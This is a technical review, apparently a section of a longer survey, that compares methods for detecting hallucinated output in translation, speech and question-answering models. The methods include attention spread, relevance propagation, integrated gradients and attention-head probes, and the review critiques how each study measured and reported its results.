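| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
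| Distance from even attention | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Both combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Distance from even attention identifies fully detached translations well. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of them wrongly flags only 3% of other translations. But a threshold that catches 90% of strongly detached translations wrongly flags 88% of the others, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Strongly detached translations take some content from the source, such as the city of Stockholm, and their attention is apparently often no more concentrated than that of a correct translation. The same seems true of many repetitive translations.

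Distance from good translations does much better on repetitive translations, but part of this advantage comes from length rather than attention. Repetitive translations are too long for their sources, so the detector compares them with good translations of longer sentences, whose attention covers more positions. When Guerreiro and colleagues stopped matching by length, the overall AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Position also matters, since the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.82 when they counted every shift of attention equally, regardless of distance.

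This detector is worse on fully detached translations, and wrongly flags 37% of other translations when set to catch 90% of the detached ones. One possible reason is that its score depends on how far weight must move to be spread evenly across the sentence. Weight concentrated in the middle has, on average, half as far to move as weight concentrated at either end, so a sharp peak in the middle may not look very unusual.

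Even the combined detector misses some serious failures. In some of the fully detached cases, the model copied the German sentence without translating it, and the attention moved along the sentence normally. The copy is useless as a translation, but the detector is technically right not to flag it, because the output does depend on every source word. The detector also misses mild repetition, as in "unmistakable in design and design".

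The dataset probably makes concentration look like a weaker signal than it is. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins chose several hundred of the translations because their attention was concentrated on the end-of-sentence token or left many source words out. Many of these were correct, and each counts against a detector that treats concentrated attention as suspicious. A random sample of correct translations would contain far fewer such cases. On the other hand, the dataset includes only hallucinations that at least one of the ten methods could find. Guerreiro and colleagues saw similar trends in Romanian-to-English and Nepali-to-English translation, but they had to derive those hallucination labels from general quality ratings.

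### The same few words at every step

Xu and colleagues separated three explanations that earlier papers had tended not to distinguish. A hallucinating model might rely too little on the source as a whole, rely on only a few source tokens, or rely on the same source tokens at every step. The first explanation concerns source share and the second concerns spread. The third is separate from both, because a model could attend evenly to the whole sentence at every step and still be relying on the same tokens throughout.

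They measured contributions with layerwise relevance propagation, the method that Voita and colleagues had adapted to translation models. It starts from the score of the output word and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit in the network divides its score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each of them raised its value. Leaving out a small constant term, the score that unit *j* passes back to unit *i* is

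*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *R*ⱼ · *z*⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*⁺ₖⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the score of unit *j* and *z*⁺ᵢⱼ is the input it received from unit *i*, set to zero if negative. If a unit with a score of 0.5 received inputs of 3, 1 and −2, it passes back 0.375, 0.125 and nothing. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so these scores give the source share as well as the spread.

To get enough hallucinations, the researchers damaged the source sentences of an English-to-Chinese model by deleting letters, capitalizing random words, or inserting a stray token at the beginning. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if the original translation was good and the new one had almost nothing in common with it, unless the model had merely copied the source. This gave 2,200 pairs of a normal and a hallucinated translation of nearly the same sentence. Every source had 30 tokens, and the researchers looked at most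 at the first 15 tokens of each translation, so length can't explain the differences.

The first explanation failed because source share was slightly higher in the hallucinated translations, by about 0.1. Voita and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had induced hallucinations artificially by making the model continue from a random opening.

To test the second explanation, Xu and colleagues scaled the contributions so that the average source token has a value of 1, then measured the proportion of tokens above a threshold. This "high-contribution ratio" should be lower for hallucinations if they rest on fewer tokens. To test the third, they measured "staticity" by cutting the translation into segments of one to three tokens, averaging the source contributions within each segment, and taking the cosine similarity of neighbouring segments. If the contributions of three source words are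 (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one segment and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the next, the similarity is 0.26. If they don't change, it is 1. The longer segments presumably help detect loops, since a model that keeps repeating a two-word phrase may alternate between two source words, and its contributions then look static only when averaged over both words of the phrase.

The table gives the average difference between hallucinated and normal translations in standard deviations. A minus sign means the value is lower for hallucinations.

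| Measure | Contributions from | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-contribution ratio | relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| High-contribution ratio | attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity | attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |

Relevance propagation supported both the second and third explanations. Hallucinations relied on fewer source tokens, and these stayed the same from step to step. For fluent hallucinations, however, attention weights alone would have suggested that the model used more of the source than in normal translations, and that the tokens it used varied more from step to step.

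The result for the high-contribution ratio deserves some caution, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference, separately for attention and for relevance propagation. Whether the ratio rises or falls as contributions become more concentrated can depend on the threshold. Suppose ten source tokens contribute equally in one translation, each with a value of 1, while in another two tokens have a value of 3 and the other eight have 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1 for the even case and 0.2 for the concentrated one, but a threshold of 1.5 gives 0 and 0.2. The opposite signs in the table could therefore come partly from different thresholds.

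Their comparison of positions doesn't depend on a threshold. In hallucinated translations the contributions were concentrated at the beginning of the source sentence, while in normal ones they were higher towards the end, perhaps because the model uses the end of the source to determine when to stop. The concentration at the beginning also appeared when the damage was spread at random over the sentence, so a stray first token probably isn't the only cause.

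Xu and colleagues then trained a very small classifier on the damaged sentences and tested it on translations of undamaged text, which three bilingual annotators had labelled. The classifier used staticity and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on European Union legislation translated from German into English, and 0.97 on English talks translated into Chinese. The same classifier with attention weights instead of relevance propagation reached only 0.70 and 0.69.

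Nearly all of this came from staticity. Without it, the figures dropped to 0.77 and 0.80, while without the contributions of individual tokens they were 0.93 and 0.96. The high-contribution ratio was not one of the inputs, so the experiment on undamaged text gives much stronger support to the claim that the contributions stay static than to the claim that they are few.

Hallucinations made up 45% and 27% of these test sets. They are much rarer in translations of ordinary news, and when the classifier was run on 10,000 news sentences, nine of the 20 translations it ranked as most likely to be hallucinations actually were.

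### How much the source contributes in total

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, returned to source share. They reasoned that if a hallucination is a translation detached from its source, the source should contribute little to it. They used ALTI+, which writes each layer's output as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and measures how much each vector contributes to the sum. The source share for one translated word is the total contribution of the source tokens, and they averaged this over the whole translation.

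They tested it on the labelled German-to-English translations, where the model had hallucinated without any damage to its input. Low source share identified the fully detached translations with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the model's confidence. When ALTI+ is set to find 90% of these translations, about a third of the translations it flags are not fully detached (a precision of 67%). At the same 90%, more than two thirds of those flagged using the model's confidence are not fully detached.

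For hallucinations of all types, the AUROC was 0.849, and precision at the same level of detection was 12.5%, which is very low. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations among the dataset's 3,415 translations, so flagging every translation would already give a precision of 9.5%. They suggest that the cause is averaging over the whole translation, since a few invented words barely change the average. The scores of strongly detached translations fell into two groups, one resembling those of full hallucinations and the other those of ordinary errors.

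This success is hard to reconcile with the slightly higher source share that Xu and colleagues found. The two groups used different attribution methods and language pairs, but the way the hallucinations arose may matter more. A stray or misspelled token could trigger a memorized sentence. The source would then strongly influence the output through one bad token, so both source share and concentration would be high. In undamaged text, the model may instead stop using the source. This would fit the fully detached translations in the German-to-English data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found only 44 different texts among them, so the model was giving the same output for different sources. Few of the 44 were exact copies of training sentences, but they contained long stretches that occur often in the training data.

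Source share and spread are almost equally good at finding hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues ran ALTI+ on the same data as their own detectors, and its AUROC was 0.98 for fully detached, 0.74 for strongly detached and 0.71 for repetitive translations, compared with 0.96, 0.72 and 0.70 for distance from even attention. The two measures are not arithmetically linked, because cross-attention weights sum to 1 whatever the source share is. Their scores are probably close because concentrated attention and a low source share tend to occur in the same translations, although similar AUROC figures don't prove this.

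If they do occur together, concentrated attention needs a different explanation from that of the broad-support hypothesis, which holds that an unsupported answer rests on a few cues. A cross-attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when the decoder isn't using the source, and Guerreiro and colleagues describe this weight as collecting on punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. The translation "The staff were very friendly and helpful" surely doesn't rest on a comma. It may rest on "Zimmer" (rooms), which could be enough to trigger a stock sentence from hotel reviews, or on almost nothing in the source. Concentrated attention is a warning sign in both cases, but it shows what the output depends on only in the first.

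### Speech models

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, measured source share and spread side by side in newer models, which take recorded speech as input and write text. They studied two of them, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. In these models the source tokens are short stretches of audio, and the same heads attend to the audio, the instructions and the words already written. For each head they calculated four values and averaged them over the steps of the output:

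- AudioRatio is the attention on the audio divided by the attention on the audio and the words already written, so it is a kind of source share.
- AudioConsistency is the correlation between the audio attention at one step and at the next, and is close in spirit to staticity.
- AudioEntropy is the entropy of the audio weights after rescaling them to sum to 1.
- TextEntropy is the same for the text part of the input.

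A logistic regression then learned one coefficient for each value of each head.

The training data were 40,000 recordings in English, German, French and Spanish from VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament. Waldendorf and colleagues labelled 1,950 transcripts by hand, found 142 hallucinations, and used these to set a rule, based on word errors and differences in meaning, that labelled the rest automatically. The rule was correct for 98% of the transcripts it labelled as hallucinations, but it found only 44% of all hallucinations. The labels therefore cover mostly severe cases, and some of the transcripts labelled normal are hallucinated.

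Waldendorf and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of detection. Guessing would score about 0.03, the proportion of hallucinations. On unseen parliamentary speeches, AudioRatio, which measures source share, scored 0.67 for Voxtral and 0.56 for Qwen on its own. Adding AudioEntropy, which measures spread, and the other two values raised this only to 0.69 and 0.58. The best method that doesn't use attention, the model's uncertainty about its own words, scored 0.44 and 0.49. AudioEntropy needed around 30 or more heads to match the other values. When they made the classifier discard most of its inputs, it kept mainly AudioRatio and AudioConsistency. Staticity similarly accounted for most of the performance in Xu and colleagues' work.

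The experiment doesn't show whether concentrated attention to the audio is a good or a bad sign, because the regression could give each head's entropy a positive or a negative coefficient. The paper introduces AudioEntropy as a measure of uncertainty about the audio, which suggests that attention should be more spread out during hallucinations, but its main illustration shows the reverse. In one head of Voxtral, attention moved steadily along the recording during a correct transcription. When the model hallucinated a chairman's formula giving a Mr Flack the floor for a minute and a half, attention concentrated on the first moments of the audio. This resembles the concentration at the start of the sentence that Xu and colleagues found, though it is only one head and one example.

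The classifiers did not generalize well to other material. On recorded telephone conversations in English, Qwen's classifiers flagged between 67% and 79% of its transcripts, although only about a fifth were hallucinated. A badly placed threshold caused much of this error, but the classifiers also ranked the transcripts less accurately than the model's uncertainty did (at most 0.61 against 0.69). Voxtral's classifiers held up better, and the best one, which used only 99 values, reached 0.64 against 0.59 for uncertainty.

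Classifiers trained on transcription failed on speech translation for both models, scoring 0.15 for Qwen and 0.08 for Voxtral, where guessing would give 0.05. The labels may be partly responsible, since Waldendorf and colleagues counted the 5% of translations with the lowest quality scores as hallucinations. After training on translation data, classifiers with all four values reached 0.43 for both models, compared with 0.39 and 0.38 for AudioRatio alone. The other values therefore added somewhat more in translation than in transcription. This would be expected if translation depends more on covering the whole source, but AudioConsistency or TextEntropy could equally be responsible.

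Waldendorf and colleagues also compared the 50 most informative heads for each value in the two tasks. For AudioConsistency, 16 of the 50 were the same in Qwen and 13 in Voxtral. For AudioEntropy, only five were the same in Qwen and four in Voxtral. With about a thousand heads in each model, two or three would match by chance.

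## Factual questions answered from memory

A translation model's input contains everything its output should say. A question answered from memory, such as "What is the capital of Germany?", only has to identify the right fact, and a single name may be enough for that. Snyder and colleagues therefore predicted low attribution entropy for correct answers and high entropy for wrong ones, as in their Sliema example. The translation studies found the opposite pattern. Snyder and colleagues presented their study at the KDD data-mining conference in 2024, and the models they used are now several generations old.

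### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because ordinary gradients can miss an input that matters. In their example, the output equals the single input until the input reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant, even though an input of 0 would have given an output of 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

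Snyder and colleagues applied the method to a question as follows:

1. Replace the vector of every question token with zeros. This is the baseline.
2. Move all the vectors from zero to their real values in 50 equal steps.
3. At each step, calculate the gradient of the first output token's probability with respect to every number in every vector.
4. Average the 50 gradients for each number, and multiply the average by the number's real value.

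The scores should then add up to the difference in the output token's probability between the baseline and the question, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the total and confirming that the output at the baseline is close to zero. Snyder and colleagues don't report either check. Using a different baseline can change the scores dramatically, according to *Week 7*, a Bau Lab course page on attribution.

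Even exact scores can give a misleading count of the tokens an answer needs. Suppose an answer needs two clues, with strengths of 1 and 3, and the output equals the strength of the weaker one. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the weaker clue, because strengthening the other one never changes the output along the path. An older method, which averages over every order of adding the clues, gives each clue half the credit. The entropy of the scores is zero with integrated gradients and ln 2 with the older method, although the answer needs both clues. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

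The procedure gives a score for each of the thousands of numbers in a token's vector. To get one score per token, Snyder and colleagues took the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. They chose it because earlier work had found that it performed at least as well as the alternatives. But squaring removes the signs, so even a token that counts against the output gets a positive score. The norms also don't add up to the change in probability, so they lack completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. Using the norm therefore removes much of the reason for choosing this method.

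The norm can also make concentrated evidence look spread out. For simplicity, suppose a question has three tokens whose vectors have only two numbers each:

| Token | Scores of its two numbers | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| "of" | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| "Germany" | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The effective number of tokens *e*ᴴ is 1 when calculated from the sums, which assign the entire change in probability to "Germany", and 2.9 when calculated from the norms, close to the maximum of 3. The norms add up to 1.48, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Real scores may not cancel this completely, but some cancellation is likely in vectors with thousands of numbers.

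### Six models and four sets of questions

Snyder and colleagues tested two sizes each of three open models: OpenLLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters), OPT (6.7 and 30 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). They gave each model 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, without the accompanying documents. They also used templates to make questions from T-REx, a collection of facts that each consist of two names and the relation between them. There were 10,000 questions about capitals ("What is the capital of England?"), 7,379 about founders ("Who founded Amazon?") and 10,000 about birthplaces ("Where was Tsar Peter I born?").

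An answer, which could be up to 100 tokens long, counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. The three researchers checked this rule by hand on 100 of Falcon-40B's trivia answers and found it right for 98. In one of the two failures, the model had only repeated the question "Which British Prime Minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton?", which counted as correct because "Earl of Stockton" was among the accepted answers. The researchers report no such check for the template questions, on which the models did much worse. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 67% on trivia and from 6% to 13% on birthplaces.

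The entropy of the attribution scores was slightly higher for wrong answers on TriviaQA, as predicted, but on the three template sets it was on average lower for wrong answers. All the differences were fairly small, and entropy depended more on the set of questions than on the model.

Question length could have affected these comparisons, and Snyder and colleagues don't report controlling for it. Template questions of the same type differ only in the name, so their length depends on the number of tokens in the name. Rare names tend to have more tokens and are presumably harder to answer questions about, so length should raise the entropy for wrong answers. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the lower entropy on the template sets, but it might explain part of the small difference on TriviaQA.

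Snyder and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from four kinds of internal evidence, using 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing. For attribution, they used a recurrent network that processes the question tokens' scores in order. For the others, they used a network with one hidden layer, which took as input either the probabilities of all possible first tokens, the last layer's self-attention, or the output of that layer's feed-forward block. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

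| Evidence | TriviaQA | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | 0.48–0.62 | 0.34–0.68 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.42–0.51 |
| Output probabilities | 0.60–0.71 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Self-attention | 0.65–0.71 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Feed-forward values | 0.64–0.74 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.71–0.80 |

Snyder and colleagues conclude that attribution does slightly better than chance on TriviaQA and no better than chance on the template sets. On the template sets, 14 of the 18 attribution classifiers scored below 0.5, some too far below to be explained by chance. With about 2,000 test questions on capitals, a classifier that had learned nothing would usually score within 0.03 of 0.5, but the lowest score is 0.34.

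The accuracy figures in the same paper make this stranger. OpenLLaMA-7B got 44% of the capitals right, so a classifier that called every answer wrong would be correct about 56% of the time. The attribution classifier and the self-attention classifier were each correct 70% of the time, yet their AUROCs were 0.35 and 0.76. Both Falcon models show a similar mismatch on capitals. A classifier can be this accurate with such a low AUROC only if it ranks the answers very oddly. A simpler explanation would be that someone accidentally reversed the ranking when calculating the AUROC, in which case the true figure would be 0.65. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

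If this explanation is right, the attribution scores contained more information about wrong answers than Snyder and colleagues concluded, but this still wouldn't support their prediction about concentration. The classifier processed the scores token by token, so it could have used the length of the question, or which word had the highest score, rather than how spread out the scores were.

### A newline instead of an answer

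A more basic problem is that the attribution scores mostly don't explain the answers. Snyder and colleagues calculated them for the first token the model generated, which was a newline in 96% of responses. When a model responds to the question about Germany with a newline and then "Berlin", the scores show which words of the question made the newline likely. The question mark may matter more than "Germany", which probably has little effect because a newline would be just as likely after a question about France.

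This might also explain why the weight in the Sliema example fell on "town" and "island" instead of "Sliema". If that response also began with a newline, the scores don't show how the model produced the answer "Malta".

The newline is much less of a problem for the other classifiers. Snyder and colleagues point out that the model has processed the whole question by this stage, and that its internal values contain far more information than the newline itself. Those values may already include information about the upcoming answer, or about whether the model can answer correctly. Attribution scores leave this out because they measure only what affects the probability of the newline.

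Snyder and colleagues tried combining the evidence over all generated tokens, and using only the last token, and saw no meaningful improvement. But these results are inconclusive. Falcon-7B followed "Berlin" with a sentence about immigrants, students and a multicultural atmosphere, so an average over the whole response would mostly describe other words, and the last token would usually not be part of the answer. A better test would calculate the scores for "Berlin" itself. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) had already calculated integrated gradients for every token of a translation, and used the entropy over source tokens as one input to a classifier of hallucinated tokens.

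Later studies also suggest that the answer is more useful than the prompt for detecting wrong answers. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) trained detectors of wrong answers for the newer model Qwen3.5-9B and removed the features of one part of the text at a time. When the model answered from memory, removing the question's features had almost no effect on detection and sometimes improved it, while removing the answer's features reduced performance the most. Even then, AUROC fell by only 0.03 on trivia questions, so much of the information must also be available elsewhere. van Dijk similarly found that attention measured over the answer tokens predicts correctness better than attention measured only over the prompt.

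### Questions with one informative name

Template questions would be a poor test of the prediction even with scores for the right token. In "What is the capital of Germany?", only "Germany" distinguishes the question from thousands of others. A model that has learned the answer would depend mainly on that token, but so would a model that guesses a German-sounding city, so the entropy could differ only slightly between them. Trivia questions are a fairer test because they contain more clues, and the small difference there was in the predicted direction.

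Some wrong answers may depend on even fewer words than correct ones. Falcon-7B continued "Tsar Peter I was born in" with "1984" and an art history degree from the University of Rijeka in Croatia. The continuation fits "was born in" but seems unaffected by "Tsar". *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations generally arise when a model relies on an incomplete or misleading sequence of tokens that it associates with some output from training, and it traces hallucinations in small and large models to specific sequences. This would fit the lower entropy for wrong answers on the template sets, although finding a few misleading tokens behind a wrong answer doesn't show that correct answers depend on more.

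Another limitation is that the labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether the model knew it or guessed. A model could guess "Moscow" for Peter's birthplace from the word "Tsar" alone, and the answer would be labeled correct. If a model had learned a false birthplace and recalled it from the full name, the answer would be labeled incorrect, even though the attribution pattern would be the same as for a model that had learned the true one.

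### Later tests of attribution entropy

*DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adopted the prediction for a system that looks up documents only when a model needs them. Before Llama-2-7B answers, a classifier predicts from the question's attribution entropy whether the model is likely to get it wrong. Guo and colleagues trained and tested this classifier on 5,201 questions made from Wikipedia, and labelled the model's answers with the matching rule that Snyder and colleagues used.

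Their proof shows only that entropy is high for an even distribution and close to zero for a concentrated one, which is true of entropy in general. They present it as proof that attribution entropy is high for hallucinations and low otherwise, but the link to hallucination comes from how they label the two cases. They measured what they call a "subtle difference" in entropy between correct and wrong answers, and they don't report an AUROC for this classifier.

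Removing the classifier from the full system lowered performance only slightly on four sets of questions. On one set, for example, the share of exactly matching answers fell from 0.266 to 0.258, or about eight questions in a thousand. Even this small benefit may not come from attribution entropy, because the paper also lists the question, the model's answer and the reference answer among the classifier's training inputs.

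Studies that measure the entropy of attention rather than attribution have conflicting results. Ostmeier and colleagues associate broad attention with wrong answers, whereas van Dijk finds that attention tends to be less evenly spread when the answer is wrong.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) avoids the newline problem by starting from the point where a model prefers a wrong token to the right one, and attributing that preference to input tokens. On tests of instruction following, agent tasks and programming, the attribution scores alone revealed a recognizable problem in most failures, such as too little weight on relevant tokens. The signs of the scores were also useful. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B behaved correctly and gave a token clearly negative relevance, which an L2 norm would have made positive. The study sorts failures by what is visible in the scores and doesn't compare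 the scores' entropy, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers depend on more tokens than correct ones.

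## The spread of individual attention heads

It is surprising that Ostmeier and colleagues and van Dijk disagree about whether wrong answers go with broad or narrow attention, because their studies do almost the same thing. Both compute one number per attention head for how widely it spreads its weight while the model writes an answer. Both then train a logistic regression on these numbers, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct as

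P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + Σₖ βₖ*x*ₖ))

Here *x*ₖ is the number for head *k*, and training fits *b* and the coefficients βₖ to answers labelled correct or incorrect. Both studies add an L1 penalty on the sum of the |βₖ|, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the heads. But they define *x*ₖ slightly differently: Ostmeier and colleagues use 1 − Σ*w*ⱼ², which rises as attention spreads, while van Dijk uses the divergence from even attention, which falls as it spreads.

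### Broad attention and unsettled heads

Ostmeier and colleagues derive their feature from the way training changes a head. A small change in *s*ⱼ, the score from which softmax computes a token's weight, changes that weight at the rate

∂*w*ⱼ/∂*s*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ(1 − *w*ⱼ)

Adding this up over all tokens gives 1 − Σ*w*ⱼ², which is their feature. It is zero when one token has all the weight. During training, the error signal reaches the scores through these derivatives, so a head with all its weight on one token hardly changes, while a head with broad attention can change a lot. Ostmeier and colleagues therefore see broad attention as a pattern that further training could still change, and they expect answers that rely on heads with this pattern to be wrong more often. Computing the feature doesn't require the correct answer.

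The argument is incomplete because the derivatives show only how easily the weights could move. Whether training would move them also depends on the error. If a head in the lighthouse example put 0.5 on each of the two years to work out "93", its value would be 0.5, even though it is doing what the question requires and there is no reason for training to change it. A head that wrongly put all its weight on "First" would get 0, the value for a perfectly settled head.

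Ostmeier and colleagues tracked the spread of each head's attention in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, during training, along with the model's accuracy on trivia questions. They also measured how much each head contributed to a probe on the finished model. The heads with the broadest attention contributed most. This fits the argument, but there is a simpler explanation. A head that always puts nearly all its weight on one token has a spread near zero for correct and wrong answers alike, so a probe can't learn anything from it. The result also doesn't show that a head spreads its attention on a particular question because the model learned too little about that question.

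### Trained probes and plain averages

An earlier version of the paper tests two Llama models and three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from supplied passages) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The probe's average AUROC was 0.88 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.76 on the other two. A probe that used the ratios from *Lookback Lens*, which compare attention on the supplied text with attention on the model's own words, reached 0.86 and 0.70.

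Ostmeier and colleagues conclude that the spread of attention generalizes better than its location. But these ratios distinguish only two locations, and the trivia questions come with no document to attend to. The advantage on unseen datasets also varied from 0.12 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.01 for the largest.

A later version of the paper covers five datasets and replaces one Llama model with Google's Gemma-4-12B. In that version, the trained probe scored 0.87 on its own dataset and 0.74 on others, where it did no better than the untrained average over all heads. So the learned coefficients considerably improve prediction on a familiar dataset but, on average, don't help on a new one.

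The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Plain average over heads | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The plain averages come from the later version with five datasets and the probe results from the earlier one with three, so small differences between columns mean little. But the Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B clearly differ. The prediction that wrong answers go with broader attention holds in the Qwen3 models, where the plain average does as well as a probe trained on other data. It hardly holds in Llama-3.1-8B, where the plain average is barely better than guessing, even though the individual heads contain plenty of information that the probe can use.

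Ostmeier and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B is a "non-thinking" model, one that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. This could matter because attention tends to be broader over longer text. If the Qwen3 models reason for longer on questions they get wrong, their attention could be broader on those questions simply because more text precedes the answer.

The labels may also inflate some of the results. When Ostmeier and colleagues made the models' word choices more random, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 0.39 to 0.12, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Many of these responses probably failed for a reason other than choosing the wrong option, such as not repeating the option in the required form. If some responses already failed that way in the main experiment, part of the high AUROC on this dataset may come from detecting badly formatted answers.

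### Extreme concentration in wrong answers

Van Dijk presented the other study in July 2026 at a student workshop of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The probe takes the heads' divergence values as input, averaged over the steps of the answer. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B).

| Dataset | Type of question | AUROC |
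|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice on common misconceptions | 0.89–0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia without documents | 0.84–0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Questions with passages | 0.78–0.80 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.77–0.95 |

The TruthfulQA result is the least certain, because each run used 272 questions and kept only a fifth of them for testing.

Van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence values for each answer. The main finding is that wrong answers had higher values than correct ones at all three percentiles. The gap was widest at the 99th, so the difference lies mainly in the most concentrated attention. The paper's introduction and method suggest the opposite result, because the introduction links concentrated attention to reliable knowledge and the method treats even attention as maximum uncertainty.

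Another experiment in the paper seems to suggest otherwise. Replacing each head's average over the answer with its maximum made prediction much worse, which van Dijk takes as evidence of consistent diffusion rather than isolated spikes. The two results would be compatible if a few heads stayed very narrow throughout a wrong answer. Those heads would fill the top percentiles, but taking the maximum would only add noise from the most extreme step.

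Length is a bigger problem for the percentile result, because the maximum divergence, ln *T*, rises with the number of tokens. A head with all its weight on the first token has a divergence of 3.56 when there are 35 tokens and 4.09 when there are 60, although its attention hasn't changed. Longer answers will therefore tend to have higher top percentiles.

Van Dijk checked answer length and prompt length on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B and found AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.44. The 0.36 becomes 0.64 when the ranking is reversed, so longer answers were more often wrong. Length can't explain a probe that reaches 0.84 on the same dataset, but it could explain part of the shift in the top percentiles.

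Other studies have also found that wrong answers are often longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses are consistently longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. In one dataset examined by *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of one model's responses to 0.85 in the longest. The uncertainty measures in that study did not consistently depend on length, whereas divergence depends on length because of its formula.

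The effect could be larger on GSM8K, where van Dijk cut answers off after 256 tokens. A solution cut off before its result would probably count as wrong, and it would also have the maximum length. This might help explain the AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen3-4B, far above the 0.77 and 0.79 of the other two models.

The paper also claims that the signal is concentrated on factual words such as names and numbers. On TriviaQA, 73% of the words above the 99th percentile were named entities. But 67% of all the words analyzed (961 of 1,445) were named entities, so most of this result reflects how common they are in trivia answers. About 15 words were above the 99th percentile, and about 11 of them were named entities, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

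### Heads with opposite signs

Neither study found a rule, such as "narrow attention means a wrong answer", that applies to every head. Ostmeier and colleagues report that some heads contribute positively to predicting a correct answer and others negatively, and admit that their theory doesn't fully explain this. Van Dijk cautions that high divergence in a particular head doesn't by itself imply a wrong answer.

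A probe can predict well without such a rule, even when no single head is very informative. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and each head's spread differs between correct and wrong answers by a fifth of a standard deviation. The spread is larger for wrong answers in 50 heads and smaller in the other 50. If the values follow bell curves, one head alone gives an AUROC of 0.56. Averaging all the heads gives 0.50 because the differences cancel. But if the heads vary independently, a probe that learns the right sign for each head reaches 0.92. Real heads overlap in what they do, so a probe would gain less from combining them. Llama-3.1-8B still shows the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the plain average and 0.85 for the probe.

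With 60 heads attending more broadly on wrong answers and 40 more narrowly, the plain average would give an AUROC of 0.61. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that attention is broader in wrong answers, although 40 of the heads show the opposite.

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* provides some evidence that such differences between heads are stable. It compares how each head divides its attention among sources in two halves of the data. On faithful output, the heads' averages in the two halves correlated at 0.9999 or higher. The changes that came with hallucination were also similar in both halves. The tenth of heads that changed most in one half accounted for 21% to 33% of the total change in the other, about two to three times the share expected by chance, but most of the change was in the remaining heads. Because the study measures where attention goes, it supports the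 idea that changes differ by head but doesn't show that spread changes in the same way.

The sign of a coefficient doesn't always show how a head behaves, either. One head's spread might increase with both the difficulty of a question and the length of the text, while a second head's spread increases only with length. A probe can isolate difficulty by subtracting the second head's spread from the first's. The two heads then have coefficients of opposite sign, although neither becomes narrower on difficult questions. Mixed signs in a probe are therefore weaker evidence that heads behave in opposite ways than the failure of a plain average when the probe succeeds.

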